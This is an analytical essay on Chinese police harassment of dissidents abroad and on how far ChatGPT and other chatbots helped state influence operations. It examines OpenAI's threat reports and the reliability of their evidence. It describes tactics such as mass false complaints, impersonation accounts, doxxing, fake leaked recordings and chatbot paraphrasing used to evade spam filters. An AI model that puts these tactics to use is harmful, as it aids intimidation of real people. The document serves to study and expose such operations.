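Something very similar did happen in August 2023. OpenAI found a report from that October by Voice of America's Chinese service that false news of Jie's death had spread on the Chinese internet, along with mass-produced obituaries, memorial photographs and pictures of gravestones. It also found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which was opened in July 2023 and posted an obituary on 24 August. OpenAI could not attribute the account to any particular operation.

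The rumour circulated inside China, where the authorities block X. If Jie denied it on X, most people who had seen the rumour would not have seen the denial. Those people presumably included some of his relatives and old friends.

In a second smear, according to the user, operators invented claims that linked three dissidents to an earlier accusation of sexual abuse against one of them. When investigators searched for the three names together, they found matching material on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance and other sites, starting around mid-2023. It always named the same three people, often in homophobic and pornographic language. Unrelated gossips would have had little reason to name exactly those three, so the repetition suggests coordination, although it doesn't show who was coordinating.

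### Impersonation and mass complaints

The user described two efforts against Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X. In one, operators sent abusive replies to his posts, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his responses. The user claimed that these complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account. In the other, operators created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find a fake.

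On 29 November 2025, OpenAI's investigators found a restriction notice over Hui's profile, which readers could click past to see the account and its 11,055 followers. A search for his name returned only fake accounts using his name and picture. Some gave an email address and phone number that weren't on his real profile, possibly to bring him more harassment. Anyone could see the impersonation, but only X knows who filed the complaints and whether they led to the restriction.

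Both methods use a platform's own systems, its rules in one case and its search results in the other. In OpenAI's newsletter, Baker called this "the weaponization of platform governance", as opposed to traditional persuasion. It can work without convincing the public, as long as a moderator, or more likely an automated filter, acts on the complaints without checking them.

According to the user, the teams also opened accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, in the names of leading dissidents, in case the real people wanted to move there. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. Smaller batches imitated Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School.

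Accounts like these are easy to make in bulk. New Lines' *Critics of Beijing Face Increasing Impersonation Attacks* reports that in September 2022 someone registered more than 1,000 X accounts in the name of Safeguard Defenders within 12 hours. At least 200 were still there about a year later. Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian satirical artist, found a string of accounts impersonating him during an exhibition in Warsaw. He believed they were meant to keep people from finding his real posts, discredit him, trick his supporters into giving up private information, and divert his income to a fake online shop.

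However, not every impersonator works for the police. Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators concerned with China, has been impersonated through at least 13 lookalike email addresses. He twice traced the sender to Hong Kong and thinks it is probably one self-motivated loyalist with at most a loose connection to the state.

The user's updates also described false complaints against other people. According to the updates, one campaign used more than 50 fake accounts against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X, to post hostile comments, send terrorist images in private messages and report the account for invented violations. OpenAI could not check the private messages or the complaints.

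False complaints don't always succeed. In another case, OpenAI found an operation that used its models to write short complaints in English and Vietnamese about social media videos. The complaints were generic and cited no evidence of the violations they alleged, because the operators gave the model only each post's title and text, not the video. OpenAI saw no sign that the platforms had restricted any of the posts. As described, the Chinese teams' method against Hui was more elaborate because they first tried to provoke replies that might actually break the rules.

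### Abuse and exposure

Teacher Li is a painter who became an important source of uncensored news from China during the protests of November 2022, when people sent him photos and videos to publish on Twitter. The user described efforts to harass him and attacks on Safeguard Defenders. The account that later joined the campaign against Takaichi aimed all nine of its insulting replies at one post, in which Li quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders. According to OpenAI, the replies accused Li and the group of being foreign spies, and one meme named the group's research director.

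Li has described harassment far more serious than nine replies. In an interview for *China's rebel influencer is still paying a price* (Yuan, 2023), he said that he received death threats almost every week and had moved four times in a year. He also said that a man had turned up at his flat in Milan, though he had given the address only to the Chinese consulate. These events came before the banned user's requests to ChatGPT, and nobody has tied them to the user's teams. But they show what a target may already be dealing with when he reads an insult from a stranger.

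Not all of Li's harassers have been police. In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning another group of accounts that had looked up public information about him and asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. The users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. If officials hire companies for this work as well as running their own teams, a count of police staff would leave out some of the people involved.

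The website revealscum.com published dissidents' personal details, judging by the user's description, to put psychological pressure on them. OpenAI says its models helped with code for the site's visual theme.

Doxxing someone on a website, which means publishing their private details there, gives other people information to act on, and the site stays up after an abusive reply has disappeared from view. Human Rights in China's *The Smear Campaign Against Guan Heng* describes how a pro-Beijing blogger published Guan's real name, date of birth, university and home address soon after he posted a YouTube video under a pseudonym in October 2021. Although Guan was living in the United States, he faced threats to his safety, and his family faced harassment. The blogger started the attacks without a team of operators, and probably without AI, and they went on for more than four years.

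### Pressure offline

The user repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline work, especially against critics inside China, where the police have powers that fake accounts lack. According to OpenAI, one update described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Another described how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to their employer or landlord, or put up posters in their home town.

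In a third case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. They then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if they showed genuine public anger. The pictures themselves were real, so an investigator looking for doctored images would have found nothing wrong with them.

Chinese police have no such powers in the United States, and both of the user's American examples involved faking official US authority. In one, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the country, that his or her public statements had broken the law. Such a warning could frighten anyone whose right to stay is uncertain. In the other, operators tried to get a takedown with forged county court documents but did not follow through. OpenAI names neither the dissident nor the social media company, and it can't verify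 offline events from public posts.

The police also put pressure on people abroad through their relatives in China. Li told Yuan that officers regularly harassed his parents, and that he had lost his only source of income in Milan because the Chinese embassy had written to the company he worked with. Human Rights in China's *Top News 头条* relays a Twitter user's account of police who travelled thousands of miles to threaten the user's 80-year-old mother-in-law. Safeguard Defenders calls this "collective punishment" and says that it has increased, with exit bans and more severe harassment of people connected to activists.

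Jie Lijian, the man with the fake obituary, has reported similar pressure. The activist Chen Guangcheng recounted what Jie had told him in a podcast, Center for Human Rights' *The Barefoot Lawyer Reports on China* (2026). In late May 2026, Jie was driving home to California after protesting against the Chinese foreign minister's visit to New York when a black SUV knocked his car off a road in Utah. A cousin later phoned from China to say he wasn't safe in America and should come back, and Jie thought he could hear someone telling the cousin what to say. Chen also said Chinese pressure had led Jie's American landlord to make him move.

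Chen blames the Chinese Communist Party for all this, but the crash remains unsolved. Jie didn't get the licence number, and the police told him they couldn't find the driver without it.

Targets can be wrong about who is behind an attack. Su Yutong, a freelance reporter for Radio Free Asia, told the US Congress in 2024 that the Chinese government had harassed her for more than a decade, including with fake sex adverts that brought men to her door. NPR's *Bomb threats shadowed international reporters who covered Chinese celebrity dissident* (2025) reports that she had also suspected Beijing of a series of bomb threats, but came to doubt it after reading NPR's earlier investigation. Her doubts don't undermine the rest of her account, but they are a reason to check each incident separately, even when someone has plainly been a target for years.

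### What did AI do?

The user's updates referred to using AI to monitor social media, profile targets, translate, create content and prepare internal documents. OpenAI calls this use "systematic", but the only example it links to a particular kind of document, a monthly report, is more tentative. In that report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models. YOLOv8 detects objects in images, so it would suit sorting photos or video but can't write posts. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the teams had used any of these models.

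Monitoring is the use with the most supporting evidence from other cases. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT help with sales pitches and code for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. In 2026 a user whose language suggested a link to the Chinese public security system asked for help with a tool that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos, analyse the material in bulk and send out alerts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting the data.

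Such a system could save a lot of labour, because someone has to notice what hundreds of critics are saying, in several languages, before anyone can reply to them or complain about them. But none of these sources shows how well the tools worked or whether the banned user's teams had anything like them.

There is less evidence about how the network's content was produced. Lyngaas wrote that "other tools" had generated much of it, which readers could take to mean other AI models. OpenAI found that its own models were probably not involved, but this doesn't show how much of the content people wrote themselves.

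DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen2.5 can't have helped with the earliest cases, Jie's obituary in August 2023 and the first posts about the three dissidents, because Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The operators may have used an older model, but a fake obituary takes a few minutes to write by hand, and the 912 group had allegedly been running thousands of fake personas before chatbots were widely available.

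The fake screenshots are a clearer example of AI doing something that would otherwise take some skill. The user once suggested that false complaints had included AI-generated images as proof of violations. A convincing screenshot might persuade a moderator when an accusation alone would not. The operators still needed accounts to send the complaints from and moderators who would believe them.

### Did the harassment work?

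Most of it failed as propaganda. Only a few posts in the unit's tally drew more than 300 shares or comments, and even those counts may be inflated, because fake accounts can share and comment on one another's posts. The tally doesn't show how many of the responses came from real people.

The user's reports on dissidents were more encouraging for the operators, describing people who had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether, and accounts that platforms had taken down. OpenAI advises against taking these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment involved. But it names nobody who gave up, and three of the named targets on X, Teacher Li, Hui Bo and @xu96175836, still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

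These results are consistent because intimidation, unlike persuasion, doesn't need a large audience. A terrorist image sent in a private message gets no public views, and only the platform sees a false complaint. If someone stops posting as a result, the public sees only that the posts have stopped.

View counts can even be misleading, because a fake account that copies Hui Bo achieves its purpose by appearing in search results in place of the real one, whether or not anyone reads its posts.

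Better measures would track how often the targets post, whether a platform has restricted them, whether they have had to move or change jobs, and what has happened to their families. Baker's preferred measure, institutional capacity, is useful for a government that wants to know what it faces, but staff and accounts are the operation's inputs and don't show how much harm it does.

Judged in this way, the harassment of Teacher Li failed if it was meant to stop him but succeeded if it was meant to make him suffer. By late 2023 his following had doubled in a year to 1.4 million, and he was spending at least five or six hours a day on X. But he told Yuan that he had cried and thought about quitting, and that he was preparing himself for the possibility of being murdered. He also called himself "a person without a future".

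Others have also kept speaking out despite the harm they suffered. Andrew Phelan, an Australian commentator on China, told New Lines that armed police had raided his home after someone sent a rape and death threat in his name. He said the stress put him in hospital but that he would not censor himself. The magazine found little evidence in 2023 that impersonation had silenced people.

That finding and the evidence from the three active X accounts share a limit, because journalists and investigators can most easily find the people who are still talking. Someone who deleted an account after a call from a parent in China may not want to tell a reporter why, and someone who decided never to post after seeing what happened to Li has no account to check. The user's claim that some dissidents gave up is about these people, so public evidence can neither confirm it nor show that it is exaggerated.

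## How strong is the evidence that ChatGPT's role was small?

The evidence is strong for the one account OpenAI banned but weak for the network as a whole. OpenAI could read what the user typed, so it was well placed to judge what that person wanted from ChatGPT. It couldn't do the same for the hundreds of colleagues the user described, who may never have used ChatGPT or may have used it through accounts OpenAI hasn't found.

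Coverage of the case often treated three claims as one, though they rest on different evidence. The best supported is that the account mainly edited status reports. OpenAI took this from its own records, which show the user's requests to polish the reports even if the reports themselves contain lies, such as a false count of the operators in a province.

OpenAI was more cautious about the posts it found online, writing that they "did not appear" to come from its models. Taiwan News left out that qualification and wrote that ChatGPT had not generated them.

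OpenAI did not find that other tools produced most of the network's content. Lyngaas wrote that they produced "much" of it, which could be well under half. Lyngaas gave no source and may have been including tools other than AI models. CyberScoop thought the group had probably used a different model to prepare the campaign against Takaichi. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has traced a post in the campaign to DeepSeek.

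OpenAI has also described the case loosely. Its June 2026 report described a person who "tried to use ChatGPT to plan" operations, then listed the attack on Takaichi together with harassing dissidents and impersonating Americans. A reader would think the user had asked for help planning all of these. In February, OpenAI had described only one planning request, which was about Takaichi.

### How can OpenAI tell whether a post came from ChatGPT?

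OpenAI's investigators can compare ChatGPT's answers with what people post, most easily by starting with an answer and searching the internet for it. OpenAI did this in the Rybar case and found exact matches on X and Telegram for many of the generated comments. A long identical passage is very good evidence that a post came from ChatGPT, because two people rarely choose the same 40 words by chance.

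In the Chinese case, investigators had no ChatGPT-written posts to look for, so they searched for hashtags and names from the user's prompts, then judged whether OpenAI's models had produced the posts they found. Failure to link a post to the models may mean that ChatGPT didn't write it, or that investigators looked in the wrong records.

OpenAI hasn't explained how it searched. The phrase "our models" suggests that it looked beyond the banned user's own conversations, but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI also hasn't said how far back its records go, which matters because some of the material about dissidents dates from mid-2023.

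Small edits don't necessarily stop OpenAI from matching a published text to ChatGPT's output. In the case of the alleged cult leader in Argentina, one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except that someone had removed the em-dashes, which many readers see as a sign of AI writing. A news site in Ghana ran another article in which the missing dashes had left the text garbled. OpenAI recognised both, but they were whole articles and it already had the originals. A ten-word comment that someone has translated, or had another model reword, gives investigators far less to match.

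A post can also have more than one source. The user behind the article in Ghana asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini, Google's AI model, and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture ended up at the top of a Facebook page about Kenya. If Chinese operators took an idea from ChatGPT and wrote the final text with another program or by hand, a search for matching text would miss ChatGPT's part.

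### How much of the network did OpenAI see?

OpenAI saw very little of the network's output. It found only a handful of posts with the campaign's hashtags and noted that platforms might have deleted others. One unit alone claimed more than 50,000 posts, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it checked.

A small sample can be informative if it is random. Suppose investigators had picked 100 of the 50,000 posts at random and found that ChatGPT had written none of them. If ChatGPT had written a share *p* of all the posts, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − *p*)^100, or about 5 percent when *p* is 3 percent. The investigators could then be fairly confident that ChatGPT had written less than 3 percent of the posts, or fewer than 1,500, provided they could recognise the text it wrote.

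The investigators' sample of posts wasn't random. They found posts by searching for things the user had mentioned, and many came from the campaign against Takaichi, which ChatGPT had just refused to help plan. Operators may have used ChatGPT less for that campaign than for others. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's share of the whole operation.

Accounts that investigators haven't linked to the network are a bigger problem. OpenAI's June report describes two groups of fake X accounts that the company judged were probably part of the same network. One group posted comments and cartoons made with ChatGPT. The other falsely complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Accounts in this second group repeatedly promoted the first, but none appeared to post text from OpenAI's models. An investigator who found only the second group would have seen no sign that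 the network used ChatGPT to write posts.

Other Chinese operators have used ChatGPT to write propaganda, sometimes against the same people. Human Rights in China's *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare* summarises an earlier investigation in which OpenAI found AI-generated attacks on Cai Xia, one of the dissidents whom fake Bluesky accounts later impersonated. One official's light use of ChatGPT is poor evidence of how other Chinese units, or even the official's own colleagues, work.

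### Which of the user's claims have support?

Much of what OpenAI knows about the network comes from the user's own descriptions. The table sorts the main claims by how well public evidence supports them.

| Support | Claims | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by a rare identifier | The "right-wing symbiont" hashtag; the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website | The user may have known of the work without taking part |
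| Consistent with public evidence | The false news of Jie Lijian's death; the smear of three dissidents; the restriction and impersonation of Hui Bo; the fake Bluesky accounts | Someone else may have done it, or the user may have read about it |
| Not checkable from public sources | 300 operators in one province; 50,000 posts by one unit; the fake immigration officials; the forged court papers; dissidents who gave up; the use of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | Only the user's word supports it |

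The hashtag is the best evidence in the table because it was still obscure when the user mentioned it. The website is a little weaker, since OpenAI had publicly exposed revealscum.com in May 2024 and anyone who visited the site could have seen its logo. The story of Jie's death is weaker still, because Voice of America had reported on it in 2023. An official who wanted to take credit for another unit's work could have used either the website or the story.

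Many of the tactics, including breaking into livestreams and recruiting influencers, also resemble those in the 2023 American complaint. This makes the user's descriptions plausible, but it can't confirm that a particular incident took place.

The best-supported claims are about harassment and propaganda. The claim about DeepSeek and the other models is in the bottom row. A reader can therefore reasonably believe that the user knew the network well and still doubt the user's account of its AI tools.

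All the documents came through one person's ChatGPT account, so they would probably be consistent even if their figures were wrong. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the user's activity "paints a clear and consistent picture" of how Chinese law enforcement works. It was more careful about the two Cambodian scams in the same report, warning that its main evidence was what the scammers had typed. That warning applies equally to the Chinese case. OpenAI also called the Chinese strategy "meticulously orchestrated", which is hard to reconcile with an unidiomatic hashtag and a Japanese campaign post with a Chinese title.

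### Did the user have reason to exaggerate?

Officials have a reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. A larger number of posts or platforms makes a unit look busy, and a superior cannot easily check whether a dissident went quiet because of the unit's work. The failures this user recorded make the reports more believable, but a unit can admit to some failures and still inflate its successes.

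The user may also have exaggerated how much the teams used Chinese AI. In October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership endorsed a nationwide "AI+" initiative to spread the technology, so a provincial official had good reason to tell superiors that the teams were trying out DeepSeek and Qwen. The phrase "experimented with" could describe even brief testing.

An official might prefer to leave ChatGPT out of the status reports. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so people there reach it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An official presumably wouldn't want to tell a superior about pasting internal police documents into an American company's chatbot. OpenAI hasn't said whether the status reports mentioned ChatGPT. Even if they didn't, colleagues could still have been using it.

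### What does OpenAI have to gain?

Only OpenAI has the logs, and its account of them favors the company. Its model refused to help smear a foreign politician, and the operators apparently turned to models made by its Chinese competitors. A news digest from the Hoover Institution (2026), a Stanford University think tank, lists headlines about OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of "free-riding" on American research two weeks before the report.

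OpenAI also used the case to make a political argument. In the company's newsletter for readers in Washington, Baker wrote that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning the norms and safeguards for its use. In June the company contrasted its "democratic AI" with "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

OpenAI's commercial interest became plainer in October 2026, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that businesses should favour Western models for cybersecurity. *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who saw her remarks as a response to competition from cheaper Chinese models. The newspaper has its own interests, but OpenAI does face that competition.

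Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had raised similar objections to coverage of an OpenAI threat report in 2025. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, she criticised NPR for a story whose only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's reports. She argued that casting China as the villain helps OpenAI lobby against regulation in the United States and draws attention away from the company's responsibility for making the tool. She also objected to a private company monitoring its users on the nation's behalf without the constraints that apply to a government.

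Bender's objection to relying on one source also applies to much of the February coverage, because reporters could describe OpenAI's findings but couldn't look at the account. Her argument about motives is a good reason to want an outside check, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and American prosecutors had described a similar police operation almost three years earlier.

OpenAI also published facts that reflect poorly on it. It disclosed that the user had used ChatGPT for editing and that the campaign against Takaichi went ahead despite the refusal. The same report described people using OpenAI's models to write propaganda and run scams. In June, OpenAI acknowledged that two Chinese operations had used American rather than Chinese models to write about American AI, and that it couldn't tell why. It would probably have left that out if it were determined to blame everything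 on Chinese models.

OpenAI also published details that outsiders can check, including hashtags, the website's address, account names and dates, and it stated that it could not prove or disprove all the user's claims. These are good reasons to trust its account of the online campaigns. They are less help in judging ChatGPT's role, because only OpenAI can look up what else the user asked for.

### Has anyone checked OpenAI's findings?

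No outside researcher appears to have published a check of the logs. The Japanese and American researchers who later studied campaigns against Takaichi worked from social media posts, so they could not have seen what the banned user asked ChatGPT.

Members of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said they were reviewing OpenAI's findings, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*. Congress can demand documents that a reporter can't, but nothing in the announcement indicates that the committee asked for the logs.

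Researchers have been asking for more data since OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in 2024, which gave summaries and selected examples. Social media companies have shared such data before. Twitter used to release sets of posts from accounts it had linked to governments, and Meta has shared material from networks it removed, which let outsiders look for patterns the companies had missed or dispute their conclusions.

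OpenAI would find it harder to do the same, because its evidence is a set of private conversations that name the people the police were harassing. It could show an edited version to a few trusted researchers under a confidentiality agreement, which would be enough to confirm what kinds of requests the user had made.

Without revealing any conversations, OpenAI could also publish how many requests the user made, how many were for editing, and how many online posts investigators compared with its records. It could say whether they searched every user's output or only the banned account's. This information would still come from OpenAI, but it would make the company's findings much easier to judge.

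Bender also criticised OpenAI for not watermarking its text. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect. If ChatGPT's text had one and OpenAI released the detector, researchers could test posts without seeing any logs. But the test would work badly on this network's posts, because short comments contain too few words to show a clear pattern and rewriting can destroy it.

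### How did China and others respond?

China denied the allegations. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told a press conference on 26 February that she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Bloomberg Government. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Says China Tried to Use ChatGPT to Smear Japanese Prime Minister* also names her, but it relies on Bloomberg and so isn't a separate confirmation.

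Jiji Press reported that Mao rejected the allegations as completely groundless at a press conference on Friday 27 February. Bloomberg's date of Thursday 26 February is right, since its story carried the quotation that day. Mao may have answered questions on both days, or Jiji may have the date wrong. The foreign ministry's English transcripts don't show which, because neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* nor the transcript for 27 February includes a question about OpenAI.

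The Chinese embassy in Washington gave a similar answer to OpenAI's next report. It said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China" (Reuters, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*). Neither reply addressed a specific finding, such as the hashtag or the website. Officials would presumably deny a covert operation whether or not it existed, so the denials are weak evidence either way.

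Teacher Li's team welcomed the report in its *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The team wrote that OpenAI had confirmed what dissidents had experienced for years, the Communist Party's use of AI for cyberattacks and online harassment. It accurately described ChatGPT's part as polishing work reports, but treated the user's figures and claims about DeepSeek and Qwen as established facts. Li and his colleagues are good witnesses to the harassment, but they are less able to know what software the operators used, because the target of an insult can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

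Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that the report "clearly demonstrates" that China is using AI to improve its information operations. His claim is compatible with a small role for ChatGPT, since he was talking about AI tools in general. But OpenAI couldn't confirm which models the teams had tried, and neither the status reports nor the posts show how much those models improved the operations. "Clearly demonstrates" is therefore too strong for this case, although OpenAI's other investigations make it very likely that Chinese operators use AI widely.

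Horowitz also said that competition between the United States and China extended to how the Chinese government plans and carries out its day-to-day surveillance and information work. The February case supports this claim better, since the only use of AI that OpenAI could observe directly was an official's editing of routine reports.

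## Where do chatbots add capability to state influence operations?

Chatbots mostly save influence operators time and help them write in languages they know badly. They are much less help in finding readers, which is where most operations fail. The gain is probably largest when an operator needs a long article good enough for an editor to publish, or wants to harass one person who will see the messages anyway.

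Added capability is what an operation can do with a tool that it couldn't do with its next best one. Suppose a unit wants 200 English comments under a video. Its staff could write them in a day with a translation program or in a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot saves most of a day and perhaps improves the English, but the unit could have produced the comments without it. If the unit has only ten accounts to post from, the saved time may be worth very little.

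The answer also depends on what the operators would otherwise use. Chatbots add something to nearly every office task if the alternative is people with ordinary software. But ChatGPT in particular may add almost nothing if the operators could use another chatbot, including one they have downloaded. The comparison with people using ordinary software is the one that shows whether AI has changed influence operations.

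| Task | Next best tool | Likely gain from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translation software, bilingual staff | Moderate, from more natural text in more languages |
| Batches of comments | Copying one message, paid writers | Large saving of labour, little extra reach |
| Long articles under false names | Copied articles, hired writers | Moderate, or large if editors accept them |
| Images and fake documents | Editing software, actors | Small to moderate |
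| Code for running accounts | Commercial software, a programmer | Moderate, and likely to grow |
| Research on targets | Search engines, staff | Small |
| Internal paperwork | Staff | Small for the campaign, larger for the author |

These are rough judgements from a few dozen exposed cases. Researchers have almost never been able to compare the same operation with and without a chatbot.

### Translation and idiom

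Chatbots let a team write for foreign audiences that would each once have required a competent translator. In the campaign defending the alleged cult leader in Argentina, which OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", Russian speakers used ChatGPT to translate articles into Argentine Spanish. The users linked to Rybar prompted in Russian and received posts in English and Spanish. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs" asked for comments in English, Italian and Japanese, and in the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwanese readers use.

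A Russian operation exposed in August 2026 shows how the older tools can fail. It promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and one of them called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans called the government the traffic-light coalition after the colours of its three parties. A translation program had probably left the word untranslated, a mistake that a current chatbot would be unlikely to make.

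Operators who have a chatbot don't always use it where it would help. One of the people in the Burke case used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for American Observer, a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet. The channel's description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Asking ChatGPT to correct the English would have fixed the sentence.

Better language helps foreign operators by making them harder to recognise, but it doesn't attract readers. In 2024, Nimmo told the public broadcaster KQED that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. The Burke posts typically got few views, whatever the language.

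### Comments in bulk

Chatbots save influence operations the most effort in writing short comments. The clearest example is "Sneer Review", a network likely based in China that OpenAI reported in June 2025. One of its targets was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The network posted a TikTok video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film, then used ChatGPT to write shocked reactions in English and Urdu. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, and the video displayed 199, so most of the apparent discussion probably came from the network itself.

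The same method does much less on a busy page. A marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write comments of up to ten words that praised President Marcos and criticised his vice-president. The company wrote in its prompts that it wanted to inundate the comment sections, but the several hundred comments it generated for one news report on Facebook were under 5 percent of the roughly 23,000 the report drew. None of the company's comments that OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, shares or replies.

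A batch of comments can make a quiet page look active, but it goes unnoticed among many others. The operators of "Trolling Stone" mostly commented on articles they had generated themselves, and their shared instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers.

Before chatbots existed, the easiest way for propagandists to produce comments was to paste the same message repeatedly. Platforms can easily detect this *copypasta* because the posts are identical, but a chatbot can reword each one. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes a 2025 experiment that tested whether rewording affects readers. Researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase messages from two American disinformation campaigns and showed 1,200 Americans the copies, the paraphrases or neither. People who saw the paraphrases were more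 likely than those who saw neither to think the false story had wide support, but people who saw the copies were not. Direct comparisons between the copies and the paraphrases showed little difference on most measures. Paraphrasing may be more useful for evading filters, because the AI detectors the researchers tried failed to recognise the paraphrases.

The other alternative was to hire people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives figures for Russia's Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 American election. The agency had 400 staff and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is about two and a half items per person each week, so either the count omits a great deal or the staff spent most of their time on work other than writing. A chatbot could produce 1,000 short items in an afternoon.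 But the agency also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, and its material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without a chatbot. Researchers still disagree about how the material affected those users.

### Articles under false names

A long article is a better test of a chatbot's writing because an editor may read it first. If the editor accepts it, the operation reaches the outlet's existing audience.

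In the case OpenAI named "No Bell", a user probably in Russia generated commentary on African politics. Much of it appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's own Facebook pages did far worse than the articles, with about 3,000 followers on one page and almost none on three new ones.

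People still did some of the work. The user sometimes pasted into ChatGPT edits and detailed feedback in Russian, attributed to a manager, so at least two people probably worked on some of the articles.

An Iranian operation used a similar method on a larger scale. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes seven invented journalists who offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 pieces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

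The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 at a rate of six or seven a month, or about one a month for each invented journalist. A few competent writers could have written that many without a chatbot, so volume can't have been the main benefit. Persian speakers who had to satisfy English-speaking editors probably gained more from having the chatbot polish their English.

Other operations filled their pages by copying articles rather than generating them. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a study of migration policy credited to an Australian professor of food science. Copying is free and supplies real scholarship, but it only helps an operation look respectable, since nobody else will have written the particular lie it wants to spread.

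### Images and fake evidence

Operators have also asked ChatGPT for pictures. A Chinese group that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon" requested comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. "Tech and Tariffs" requested political cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Few influence teams employ a cartoonist, so the operators would probably have done this work badly or skipped it without the chatbot, though hardly anyone responded to the images.

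False evidence seems to have worked better. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

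A person with a telephone could have made the Bolivian recording, since nobody knew what the invented employee should sound like. Imitating a real consul is harder, and voice-cloning software would help with that more than a chatbot would. ChatGPT's script may have made the lines more convincing, but the timing of the recording about water probably mattered more, because it came out during a crisis, when people had reason to worry about what the government would do next.

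AI video has had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos about Africa and Britain. Views per video ranged from 87 to 63,300.

### Code, research and paperwork

Software may matter more than text because it can help with distribution, for example by letting one person run 50 accounts instead of ten. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They also used it to pull usernames out of text, add links to X or YouTube, and arrange data for spreadsheets, according to OpenAI. None of this is advanced, and companies sell software for managing many accounts, but a small team may have neither a programmer nor a supplier willing to help it deceive a platform.

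Automation did not obviously help in this case, since the campaign won little authentic attention. It also leaves operators with accounts that platforms can recognise and close. The group knew this and, in a report it gave ChatGPT to edit, discussed keeping backup accounts and separating its activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice any coordination.

Without a chatbot, operators would usually research people with a search engine. The accounts in China that drafted offers of paid consulting to American officials also asked ChatGPT where US federal offices were and what particular Voice of America hosts were interested in. OpenAI says the answers came from public sources. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and had the model tailor an email to that person's career. Using a chatbot for both research and writing saves more time than using it for either alone if the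 operator has hundreds of people to approach. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied.

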